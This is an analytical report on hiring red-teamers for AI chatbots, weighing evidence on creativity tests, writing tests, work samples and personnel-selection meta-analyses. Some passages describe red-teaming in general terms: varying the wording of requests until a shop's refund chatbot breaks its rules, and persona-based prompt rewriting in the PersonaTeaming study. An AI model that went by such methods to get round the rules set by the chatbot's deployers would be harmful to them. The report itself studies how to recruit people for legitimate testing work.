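This is mildly reassuring for an employer who worries that a creativity test would select dishonest people. However, the researchers deliberately chose a form of cheating that takes no imagination. The experiment can show whether creative people are more willing to cheat, but not whether they are better at inventing ways to do it. Red-teaming depends on that inventiveness, so a test of malevolent creativity might still predict skill at red-teaming.

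### Chatbots and unsupervised applicants

Many employers would want applicants to take a creativity test at home, where they could ask a chatbot for help. Haase and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task to 14 models in February and March 2025. On the Alternative Uses Task, every model's average score was higher than the average person's, but only 0.28 percent of the models' answers were as good as those of the most creative tenth of people. The same model given the same instructions could produce both below-average and original answers.

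Applicants in late 2026 can use much stronger models than these. That may not raise their scores by much, since Haase and colleagues found no improvement on the two tests over the 18 to 24 months before their study, even though models improved at many other tasks in that time. But applicants can also ask a model for a hundred uses for a brick and submit the best ten. Doing this well shows judgement, which is useful in red-teaming, but the score no longer measures how many ideas the person can produce.

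Using a simple program raises scores on the Divergent Association Task more than copying a chatbot's answer does. Schapiro and colleagues report average scores of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A program that chooses words by their measured distance from one another averages 94.1. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, so it would beat more than 99 percent of people if scores follow a bell curve. If 20 of 200 applicants used the program, only about one of the 180 honest applicants would score as high, and nearly all of the top 20 chosen for interviews would have cheated.

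Applicants can also raise their scores without AI. The test and its scoring are public, and anyone can try it on the official website, *The Divergent Association Task measures verbal creativity in under 4 minutes*. The test's retest correlation is 0.73, so a person who took it five times and submitted the best list would gain about 4 points by luck alone, enough to lift an average applicant above roughly 70 percent of people who took it once. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, which combines earlier studies, found that people scored higher on other creativity tests when time limits were longer, and an employer can't enforce a limit on someone who has seen the questions in advance.

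Cheating is sometimes visible in the answers. When Schapiro and colleagues gave the Divergent Association Task to GPT-5.4 forty times, the model included the word "quasar" in 39 of its lists. An employer who saw that word in a dozen applications would have good reason to suspect cheating, although one such list proves nothing. Relative scoring gives some protection on the Alternative Uses Task. If 10 of 200 applicants submit the same idea from a chatbot, each gets one point for it instead of three. But an honest applicant who thought of the same idea would lose points too.

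The simplest solution is to supervise the test, bar chatbots and use questions that are not public. This makes the test more expensive, and low cost was one of the best arguments for using it. The employer could instead let everyone use a chatbot, since red-teamers often work with AI tools anyway, but the published validity coefficients would then not apply, because they come mostly from people who worked alone. Supervision also doesn't guarantee everyone a usable score. In the experiment by Reis and colleagues, 8 percent of participants gave fewer than seven valid words on the Divergent Association Task, which was too few to score.

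## Tests of writing and verbal ability

A writing test seems closer to red-teaming than a creativity test that asks people to list uses for a brick. Essay scores predict how well people write in other settings, and one study found that they also predict success at getting an AI model to build software. Both correlations are about 0.3, but neither study involved red-teaming.

### What "good writing" can mean

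A red-teamer might use at least five abilities that people call good writing. The examples below concern the shop's refund chatbot.

| Ability | Example | What it might predict |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a scenario | Thinking of a customer whose situation the refund rules don't cover | Finding novel failures |
| Persuading | Arguing for an exception to the rules | Succeeding often |
| Controlling tone and register | Writing like a teenager, then like a solicitor | Succeeding often, and finding failures that affect only some customers |
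| Phrasing an exact instruction | Repeating a request with only one detail changed | Finding out what causes a failure, and so documenting it |
| Writing a clear report | Describing the failure so that a stranger can reproduce it | Documenting failures |

These links are plausible but untested. The last column leaves out finding severe failures because that probably depends more on knowing what could hurt people than on writing ability.

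Inventing a scenario and putting it into words are different skills. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories planned, written, reviewed and revised, with a person or an AI model at each stage. When a person took one role and AI models took the rest, the stories were much more varied if the person planned them than if the person wrote the draft. Human raters judged the stories that people planned to be as creative as those the models produced alone. The study didn't require anyone to get past a chatbot's rules, but if the same holds for red-teamers who let an AI tool word their messages, an employer should care more about their ideas than their prose.

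### How writing tests work

Applicants can write a timed essay on a set topic, often for 20 or 30 minutes, or submit a portfolio of earlier work. A portfolio shows more of their range, but other people may have helped with it. Brent Bridgeman, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, writes in a document on the website of UMBC, a university in Maryland, that other people can edit an applicant's personal statement but not an essay written in a secure test centre. This argument for timed essays is stronger now that a chatbot can draft a personal statement or a portfolio piece.

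Holistic marking gives an essay one overall score, while analytic marking scores several qualities separately. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, used an analytic scheme that two writing instructors designed. Students had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept from their studies to an educated non-expert in 300 to 450 words. Markers gave up to 20 points each for suitability for the reader, paragraphs, sentences, flow between sentences, and language.

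This task resembles writing up a failure for a developer, but the marking scheme also rewards varied vocabulary and sentences. A good failure report may need consistent terms and sentence structure instead. If a red-teamer calls the same product "the bot", "the assistant" and "the agent", the developer may look for three products. An employer who wants clear reports would have to adapt the marking scheme.

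Software can mark essays too. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) describes a test of three older language models as analytic markers of graduate students' writing, in which the models received the same general guidance as human assessors. Automated marking is cheap and unaffected by fatigue, but an employer would still need to check its marks against those of people who know what a useful failure report looks like.

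### Agreement between markers

Trained markers usually agree fairly well. Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all differences between scores come from differences between the essays. *Where Student Teachers Struggle* reports values from 0.76 for awareness of the audience to 0.87 for organisation, for the average of two trained markers. Thorgeirsson and colleagues aimed for at least 0.75 and got 0.735. They asked the markers to review their scores, which lowered the correlation to 0.731. They then brought in a third marker for the 21 percent of essays on which the two still disagreed by more than ten points.

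Untrained markers vary more. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, 38 untrained crowdworkers gave holistic scores to essays by 1,805 school pupils. Their scores correlated with the official ones at 0.70 on average, but the correlations for individual markers ranged from 0.37 to 0.81. An employer who asked whoever was free to mark the essays might get a marker at either end of that range.

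Some disagreement comes from markers who are consistently strict or lenient. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* lists the usual remedies, including adding markers, training them and correcting scores statistically for strictness. The order of the essays also affects scores. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* presents evidence of assimilation, in which a marker's score for one essay moves towards the score of the essay before it. Giving each marker the essays in a different random order would stop the same applicants from benefiting with every marker.

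### How much one essay says about the next

Markers can agree almost perfectly on an essay's score even when that score is a poor predictor of how the writer will do on the next essay. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, which covers tests up to 2026, reports figures for the GRE, a US test for admission to postgraduate courses. The two ratings of a GRE essay agree about 97 percent of the time, but the reliability of the essay score is only 0.77 when people take the test again, compared with 0.88 for the verbal reasoning test. Most of the error therefore comes from the topic, the day or the writer, and better markers would not remove it.

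A reliability of 0.77 is rather low for a single hiring decision. ETS calculates that the difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 0.57 points, and advises doubling this to judge whether the difference is real, so two applicants would need to score more than 1.1 points apart on a scale from 0 to 6. A second essay would raise the reliability to 0.87, according to the formula for lengthening a test. These figures come from people who chose to retake the GRE, some of whom had probably practised in between, so they may not apply exactly to job applicants.

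### What essay scores predict in education

The most relevant outcome for an essay test is other writing. Bridgeman and Cline (*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, 2022) collected the two most recent examples of coursework writing from 217 postgraduate students. GRE essay scores correlated with the quality of this coursework at 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.46. Verbal reasoning scores had a similar correlation, 0.37. An employer could therefore predict writing quality about as well with the verbal reasoning test, which doesn't need people to mark it.

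Markers' scores in this study correlated at 0.70, but the reliability across two tasks was 0.54, so changing the task again seems to matter more than changing the marker. Both researchers had careers at ETS, which sells the GRE, but they also reported results that don't favour the essay test. Among 704 doctoral students in chemistry and engineering, essay scores did not predict who dropped out.

Essay scores can also predict broader achievement. Bridgeman and Cline cite research on more than 25,000 students at ten Florida universities, in which the GRE essay predicted postgraduate grades, often better than the verbal or quantitative test did. But many courses grade written work, which gives good writers an advantage they might not have when talking to a chatbot. The coursework correlation is more useful for red-teaming, because if a failure report is like other technical writing, an essay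 test might predict its quality with a correlation of about 0.35.

### Language aptitude and learning to program

Researchers have also asked whether language skill helps with technical work. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) tested 36 adults who had never programmed, then taught them Python in ten 45-minute online sessions. The tests included the Modern Language Aptitude Test, which measures how readily people learn foreign languages, and a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

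| Outcome | Correlation with language aptitude | Correlation with fluid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of a program they wrote | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Knowledge test | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Language aptitude predicted all three outcomes, but fluid reasoning predicted each of them better. When Prat and colleagues combined the predictors, language aptitude explained 8.7 percent of the differences in program accuracy beyond what reasoning explained, but it dropped out of the model for the knowledge test. These estimates are rough because the study had only 36 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.28 to 0.75.

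The study is well designed to test prediction, because participants took the tests before the training and all started as beginners. But learning a language's grammar quickly is a different ability from writing persuasively in a language one already knows. The result is more relevant to an employer who plans to train beginners than to one who wants good writers.

### Essay scores and AI-assisted programming

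The study by Thorgeirsson and colleagues is much closer to red-teaming. It tested 100 students on "vibe coding", which means getting an AI model to write software by describing what it should do, without looking at the code. Each student explored three small web applications, then had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, copy or extend them. The students wrote instructions, tried out the result and wrote more instructions. One of the researchers scored the finished applications without knowing who had made them.

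Like red-teamers, the students had to write messages to the model, judge its response and decide what to try next. They also took the essay test, a computer science test and a 16-question reasoning test.

| Measure | Correlation with vibe coding | After controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning test | 0.35 | – |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Quality of the prompts written during the task | 0.48 | not reported |

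The essay correlation has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. After the researchers controlled for reasoning, it fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066). Even 0.19 may be too high, because the reasoning test was short, with a reliability of about 0.63, so controlling for it removed only part of the influence of reasoning. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 0.11, or 0.13 if we also correct for noise in the essay marks.

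An employer who already uses a reasoning test would gain little from adding the essay. The study's correlations imply that the reasoning test alone has a correlation of 0.35 with vibe coding, and the best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.39. The essay adds more to the computer science test, because scores on those two were nearly unrelated.

All of the students had good English and had taken a computing course, so their narrow range of ability may have hidden a larger effect of writing. Students who used language models more frequently did worse at vibe coding (-0.26) and wrote worse essays (-0.28), so frequent chatbot use is probably a poor substitute for a test.

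The most important difference from red-teaming is that Claude was cooperating with the user. A clear description of a meal planner helps the model build it, but a clear request for something forbidden may only be easier to refuse. Novices' plain requests never worked in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Essay tests reward directness, so their correlation with red-teaming success could be lower than 0.29 or even negative. Clear writing should still help red-teamers document failures.

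### Taking the model's perspective

Good writers think about what their readers already know, and people may need to do the same with AI models. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older models. Ability alone correlated with ability with AI at only 0.34, but at 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. A test that people take by themselves may therefore miss part of what makes them good at working with AI.

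The researchers then looked for signs of perspective-taking in people's messages. In examples given by Northeastern University, where Riedl works, some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and wanted a simple explanation. People whose messages showed more perspective-taking did better with AI, but not reliably better alone. Perspective-taking had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of their ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability. Each person's perspective-taking also varied from question to question, and the AI's replies tended to be better when the person showed more of it.

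Perspective-taking could matter for red-teaming, since a person who understands what a chatbot assumes about a customer may notice when the assumption is wrong. But Riedl and Weidmann measured it from the messages people wrote. Someone might write a well-specified message out of habit, without thinking about the model, and still get a better reply. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. An employer would need a separate test that applicants could take beforehand.

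Such a test would be difficult to score. Language models rated the messages in this study, and their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.13 for a single human rater. But the models' agreement with the human benchmark was only 0.42 to 0.59, depending on the measure, so their consistency doesn't show that they measured what people mean by perspective-taking.

### Why sensitivity to wording is not evidence for writing tests

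*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns researchers who test models on psychological tasks that small changes in wording can alter what a model does. In a harmless example from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models received instructions that ended by calling them either a "skilled" or a "world-class" essayist, translator or other specialist. The "world-class" version produced the better work in 61.2 percent of comparisons. Such effects may suggest that people who choose words well will be better red-teamers, but they don't establish it.

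That conclusion holds only if good writers can tell which wording will work. Suppose there are 20 ways to phrase a refund request and a shop's chatbot grants the refund for two of them. If writing skill doesn't help people guess which two, a novelist and a poor writer who each try five different phrasings have the same 45 percent chance of success. Anyone who tries ten has a 76 percent chance. The chatbot is very sensitive to wording, but the chance of success depends on persistence rather than writing skill.

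Some features of good prose seem to have little effect on models' output. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models largely handled non-native English and rarely reproduced its errors, although their replies mirrored the organisation and vocabulary of users' writing. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), a study of software requirements, found that sentence structure affected results but varied vocabulary had no measurable benefit.

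Thorgeirsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that students who used more varied vocabulary in their prompts did better at vibe coding, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 on two measures. Both findings can be true if varied vocabulary is common among people who are good at the task for other reasons, such as reasoning ability or knowing more about what they want. Adding unusual words to a prompt would then not help, but a vocabulary test might still predict performance slightly.

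The content of a prompt may matter more than its style. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a study by Lucchetti and colleagues in which the information in beginners' programming prompts was the best predictor of success, and rewording a prompt without adding information rarely helped. Interviews in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* also suggest that students who knew more biochemistry wrote more precise prompts and were better at spotting errors in the replies. Medical knowledge might therefore improve a red-teamer's prompts to a medical chatbot more than a writing course would.

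An employer could instead test prompt writing directly, but there is no agreed way to score it. In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) found little consensus on what makes a prompt good and proposed 21 properties for judging one. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), groups of programming students with different prompting styles did not differ significantly in how well they completed the task.

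People may also learn to write better prompts quickly. *Prompt Coach* (2026) reports that professional developers' prompts scored 63 out of 100 on average before a short course with an AI tutor and higher afterwards. The same model and marking instructions produced both the feedback and the final scores, so developers may partly have learned what scores well with that model. But if the improvement is real, selecting people by a test taken before training could exclude some who would soon have caught up.

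### Editing prompts in the PersonaTeaming study

The largest correlation between a writing-related behaviour and red-teaming success is 0.79, between editing and success in *PersonaTeaming*. All 11 participants evaluate or red-team AI systems for a living. They spent about ten minutes revising prompts by hand, ten with a tool that offered set categories of harm and styles of attack, and thirty with another that rewrote prompts from the viewpoint of a person they had invented. The correlation covers only their edits to the rewritten prompts. One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times, while another made three and never succeeded.

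With 11 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be modest or very strong. Small studies also tend to overestimate correlations, because a correlation in a group this size must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and any significant result will therefore look large. The researchers say they left out most quantitative comparisons because the sample was too small and reported only the relationship that seemed robust, which makes an overestimate more likely. They present the relationship as a hypothesis for further research.

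Editing may also have little to do with writing ability. Each edit gives a participant another prompt to try, and more attempts usually bring more successes. Some participants may also have kept editing because they had nearly succeeded. All participants took a similar number of actions (15 to 21), so those who used more of them to invent people had fewer left for editing. This may explain why the number of invented people correlated negatively with success (-0.68).

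Participants' willingness to write offensive text also affected their red-teaming. Some held back when they wrote as themselves and felt freer when they wrote as a fictional character. An excellent writer can still be reluctant to write such text, and an essay on a neutral topic would not reveal that reluctance.

Participants took no writing test, so we can only estimate how well one might have predicted success. In the vibe coding study, essay scores correlated with the quality of people's prompts at 0.35. Editing correlated with success at 0.79. If a writing test predicted editing as well as essay scores predicted prompt quality, and predicted success only through editing, its correlation with success would be 0.35 × 0.79, or about 0.28. Using the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation between editing and success, it would be 0.12.

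## Hiring research on work samples and tests of general traits

Psychologists have run hundreds of studies that compare people's scores on hiring tests with their performance at work. The studies cover work samples, which are trial tasks from the job, and tests of general mental ability, the main alternatives to a creativity or writing test. Recent estimates of the correlation between scores and job performance are 0.33 for work samples and 0.22 for tests of general mental ability. Both are far below the figures in a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which researchers have cited more than 6,500 times. Some psychologists dispute the reduction for general mental ability.

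### How a meta-analysis produces one estimate

A single hiring study rarely gives a precise estimate. If 100 people take a test and their scores correlate with performance at 0.28, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.45. A meta-analysis therefore starts by averaging results across studies, giving larger studies more weight. The three studies below are invented.

| Study | People | Correlation | People × correlation |
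|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.30 | 75 |
| All | 400 | 112 / 400 = 0.28 | 112 |

Researchers then correct for noise in the criterion, which is usually a supervisor's rating, because an employer cares about how well people really work, not about one supervisor's opinion. They divide the average by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which meta-analysts often assume is 0.52 or 0.60. With 0.60, the estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.36. Researchers don't correct for noise in the test, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

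The last correction is for range restriction. It uses the ratio U, which is the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by that of the people in the studies:

corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

If r is 0.36 and U is 1.5, the result is 0.50. Together the two corrections have raised the estimate by almost 80 percent.

Ideally, researchers would correct each study before averaging, as SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, describes in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*. But few studies report the necessary figures, so meta-analysts usually take the average reliability and average U from the studies that report them and apply both to all the others. Most of the disagreement about hiring tests is about this shortcut.

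### How the estimates fell

Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of work samples at 0.54. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Roth and colleagues estimated it at 0.33, assuming a reliability of 0.60 for performance ratings and 0.80 for objective measures of performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept that figure in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The estimate had therefore fallen long before the current argument about range restriction began.

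The 1998 estimate for general mental ability, 0.51, came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of a test that the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of workplaces. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation was 0.28. Hunter's correction for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and his correction for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues kept the first correction and dropped the second. They also included jobs of every complexity level, a later set of studies of the same test, and European data. Their estimate was 0.31.

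All of those data came from the 20th century. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. An earlier conference version, which Sackett and colleagues cite, reported 0.23.

| Source | Work samples | General mental ability |
|---|---|---|
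| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Roth and colleagues (2005) | 0.33 | – |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Studies from this century | – | 0.22 |

Work samples now appear to predict job performance clearly better, but their 0.33 comes from older studies than the 0.22. If the validity of work samples has also declined, the real gap is smaller.

These figures are also not directly comparable with the correlations of 0.17 for divergent thinking tests and 0.29 for essays, which were not corrected in this way. Without the correction, the correlations are 0.16 for general mental ability and, assuming a reliability of 0.60, about 0.26 for work samples. Even these differ in the outcome they predict, which is a supervisor's rating rather than a list of creative achievements or a finished web application.

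Researchers disagree about why general mental ability predicts less than it used to. Sackett and colleagues report the suggestion that employers now count cooperation as part of performance because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute the decline to education. They analysed 649 coefficients from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability. In their view, employers use degrees in place of ability tests, which leaves fewer differences among applicants for a test to detect.

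Mercor's later advertisement for red-teamers required a degree. If Steel and Fariborzi are right, a reasoning test would add little when choosing among applicants who meet that requirement. It could be more useful to an employer that dropped the requirement and so attracted more varied applicants.

### Testing applicants and testing current staff

In a predictive study, a company might give 200 applicants a reasoning test, hire the 100 with the highest scores and measure their performance a year later. Because the low scorers are missing, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is 0.60 of its value among all applicants. U, the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the hires, is therefore 1.67.

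In a concurrent study, the company instead gives the test to its current staff, whom it hired in some other way, perhaps by interview. Their test scores vary less than applicants' only to the extent that people who interview well also do well on the test. If r is the correlation between interview and test, and s is the standard deviation of interview scores among those hired, as a fraction of the applicants', then:

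standard deviation of staff test scores, as a fraction of the applicants' = √(1 − r² × (1 − s²))

| How the company chose its staff | Standard deviation of test scores (applicants = 1) | U |
|---|---|---|
| Top half on the test itself | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Top half on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Top 30 percent on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
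| Top 30 percent on a similar test that correlates with it at 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different hiring methods. They conclude that the right correction in most concurrent studies is between zero and roughly 10 percent.

About 80 percent of the studies in hiring meta-analyses are concurrent, meaning they test current staff. But researchers can usually calculate U only from predictive studies, because only those include applicants. By applying that U to every study, they corrected the concurrent studies for range restriction that most of those studies hardly had. One European meta-analysis of ability tests based its average U of 1.61 on 20 of its 120 studies. Corrections for noise and range restriction raised its estimate from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 percent of the studies were concurrent.

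Hunter had no applicant data, so he estimated how much applicants for each job varied by pooling the scores of workers in all the jobs. This gave a U of 1.5. But employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. According to Sackett and colleagues, a U that large would be possible only if the employers had hired people by another method that correlated with the test at 0.80 or more. A later set of 264 similar studies had a U of 1.06, which would have raised Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.38 instead of 0.51.

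Sackett and colleagues therefore make no correction unless they have good information about the applicants. They accept that this slightly underestimates validity, which they prefer to a large overestimate.

### The critics' case

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reply that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. The last row of the table above is an example. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but only if the old hiring method correlates with the new test at more than 0.70 and the employer hires one applicant in ten or fewer. They think it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they also support correcting a study when the necessary information exists. Most studies of current staff don't mention how the employer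 hired them.

Other critics object that this argument relies on assumptions about hiring instead of measurements. Employers often recheck tests they already use, so they did hire their current staff using those tests. Weak workers also leave and strong ones are promoted, which further narrows the range of scores. In published data, the standard deviation of workers' scores is typically about 0.70 times that of the comparison group for ability and about 0.90 times for personality. Critics also point out that predictive and concurrent studies find similar correlations, which would be surprising if only the predictive ones had much range restriction.

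In many predictive studies, employers didn't use the test to hire anyone, which weakens that last point. Older data show lower correlations in the studies where they did, as Sackett and colleagues would expect.

The figure of 0.70 is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the comparison group. Applicants for any one job vary about 10 percent less, on average, than the whole workforce. Some critics would adjust for this by reducing Hunter's U by 10 percent, which would lower the estimate from 0.51 to about 0.46, still far above 0.31. The later studies with a U of 1.06 support the lower figure.

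Steel and Fariborzi found that corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. The low estimates are therefore probably closer to the truth for an employer hiring today, though the high ones may have been more accurate in 1983.

In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the new ranking of hiring methods misleading because it compares estimates corrected for range restriction with estimates that aren't. They would apply corrections the same way to every predictor. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply that "conservative estimation" refers only to one narrow principle, and that most of the objections are unrelated to it.

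The dispute now affects advice to employers. Woods and Patterson propose immediately giving ability tests less weight in hiring for graduate and professional jobs, and eventually removing them (summarised in University of Surrey, 2024). Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) take the opposite side in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

An employer of red-teamers can work out how much it matters whether tests of creativity and writing predict red-teaming skill. Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.38 between work samples and general mental ability. The last column below shows the validity of the best weighted combination of the two.

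| Estimates used | Work sample | General mental ability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2022, with this century's figure for general mental ability | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Adding a reasoning test to a trial task improves the forecast by 0.09 according to the 1998 estimates, but by only 0.02 according to the most recent ones. The dispute therefore matters most to an employer deciding whether to add a reasoning test. It gives little reason to drop the trial task, which has the higher figure in every row.

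### How much validity varies between workplaces

Structured interviews have the highest average validity in the new ranking, at 0.42. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. The estimate for unstructured interviews is 0.19.

Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but the figure for a particular employer could be much higher or lower. Sackett and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for chance, 80 percent of validities for structured interviews lie between 0.18 and 0.66. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview would predict performance worse than the average unstructured one does.

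A cautious employer might therefore prefer a method whose validity is lower on average but varies less. Sackett and colleagues give the example of biodata, a questionnaire about people's past experience. When researchers score it by which answers have gone with good performance, its average validity is 0.38. The low end of its 80 percent interval is 0.26, which is higher than the interview's 0.18. But this scoring requires data from many workers, and few companies employ enough red-teamers.

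Some of the variation comes from how well employers design their methods. Assessment centres, in which applicants for management jobs work through simulated tasks, predict performance better when the assessors include both psychologists and managers than when they include only one of the two. The rest may come from differences between jobs, between studies, and in what supervisors mean by good performance. An employer would have to build a trial task for red-teamers, so the task's validity could easily be well above or below 0.33.

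### Job-specific measures and general traits

The top five measures in the revised ranking are structured interviews, job knowledge tests, biodata scored in the way described above, work samples and assessment centres, all of which are specific to a job. Tests of general traits, such as ability and personality, tend to rank lower. This suggests that an employer of red-teamers should start with questions and tasks about red-teaming instead of buying a general test.

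The evidence that work samples predict job performance better than general mental ability is weaker than the ranking suggests. In the 2022 estimates, work samples lead by only 0.02. The gap is large only when the estimate for general mental ability comes from this century's studies, which drops general mental ability from 5th place to 12th.

Bobko and colleagues also object that the ranking mixes methods with traits. An ability test measures one trait, but a work sample is a method that can measure almost any trait. A trial task in which applicants probe a chatbot for an afternoon might draw on reasoning, writing, persistence and knowledge of published attacks, in unknown proportions. This doesn't matter to an employer who only wants a good forecast, but it means that a trial task can predict well without showing that creativity or writing is unimportant, because the task may work partly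 by measuring them.

A general test can also be a good choice if it closely matches what the employer wants to predict. Hough and Oswald discuss this kind of match in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*. For red-teaming, a writing test might predict the quality of failure reports better than a trial task that only counts successful attacks.

Of the common hiring methods, tests of general mental ability also have the largest average difference in scores between White and Black Americans, so relying on them tends to exclude more Black applicants. Removing the ability test from a set of six methods lowered the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that leaving the test out usually reduces validity little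 or not at all and substantially reduces the disparity. But employers would still lose some validity if they wanted Black applicants' chance of selection to be at least 80 percent of White applicants', a common benchmark.

### How far the figures apply to red-teaming

Most hiring studies measure job performance by supervisor ratings. Sackett and colleagues note that it is often unclear what supervisors considered, which could include helping colleagues and following rules as well as doing the work. A red-teamer who writes tidy reports and meets deadlines might get a high rating without finding anything new. The published coefficients are therefore probably a better guide to who will document failures well than to who will find new ones.

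Red-teaming results are also noisier than many other measures of work. Researchers who timed supermarket cashiers found that the number of items they processed per minute correlated at 0.80 between one week and another, and that the four-week average had a reliability of 0.95. The three-month count of novel failures in the earlier example had a reliability of only 0.25. At that reliability, a trial task with a true validity of 0.33 would appear to have a validity of about 0.17.

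Trial tasks and daily work also demand different kinds of effort. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, from typical performance, what they do over months. In the 1980s, the US Army measured maximum performance by having soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer marked each step on a checklist. Sackett and colleagues expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better than typical performance, which also depends on how much effort people usually make.

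An afternoon's trial in front of an employer measures something close to a candidate's maximum performance. Red-teamers spend most of their time on attempts that fail, so someone who does very well in a three-hour trial may still find less over several months than a slower but more persistent colleague. Sackett has argued that selecting for maximum performance makes most sense when an organisation's training, leadership and culture can bring people's everyday work close to their best. A company that leaves red-teamers to work alone would have more reason to look for signs of persistence, such as a record of past findings.

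The work sample figure of 0.33 also comes mostly from current staff, who were tested in 98 percent of the studies in the meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues. Among applicants who have never attacked a chatbot, a trial task might mostly measure who had recently read about published attacks. An employer could reduce this problem by first giving everyone the same short training. It could also let rejected applicants practise and try again, which makes more sense for a work sample than for a test of a stable trait.

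An employer who plans to train beginners has a better reason to use a reasoning test. Ability tests have long been strong predictors of how well people learn, and Sackett and colleagues still consider them the best choice for jobs with long and expensive training. They caution, however, that nobody had yet rechecked the training figures for overcorrection. A small study in which Prat and colleagues taught beginners Python also suggests that ability tests predict learning.

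A final difference is that much of a red team's value may come from a few rare finds, so an employer may care less about ranking everyone well than about finding the best person. The table assumes that test scores and performance follow bell curves and that the employer hires the top 20 of 200 applicants.

| Validity | Chance that a person in the top half on the test is in the top half for performance | Chance that the best of the 200 is among the 20 hired |
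|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.22 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.33 | 61% | 35% |
| 0.54 | 68% | 59% |

An employer that hires on a trial task with a validity of 0.33 is more than three times as likely to pick the best applicant as one choosing at random, but will still miss that person about two times in three. Real results could be better or worse, because red-teaming performance may not follow a bell curve. If a few people are far better than everyone else, the employer needs to know how those people score on the trial task, which can't be worked out from a correlation measured in ordinary jobs.

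## Studies of other work that consists of finding faults

Most hiring research covers jobs in which workers know in advance what they have to produce. Red-teamers and people in a few other jobs search for failures that nobody has listed. Usability evaluators look for features of a product that will confuse its users, and bug bounty hunters look for security faults in other people's websites and software. People who know the type of product they are examining tend to find more faults. Much less evidence exists on whether tests of ability or personality predict performance in these jobs. The best comparison of such tests with past results comes from forecasting, where past results predicted later accuracy about twice as well as the tests did.

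| Work | Can people find faults the owner didn't know about? | Does the target resist? | Does the target change after fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming an AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usability evaluation | Yes | No | Not during the studies |
| Bug bounties | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often slowly |
| Capture-the-flag contests | Rarely | Yes | No |
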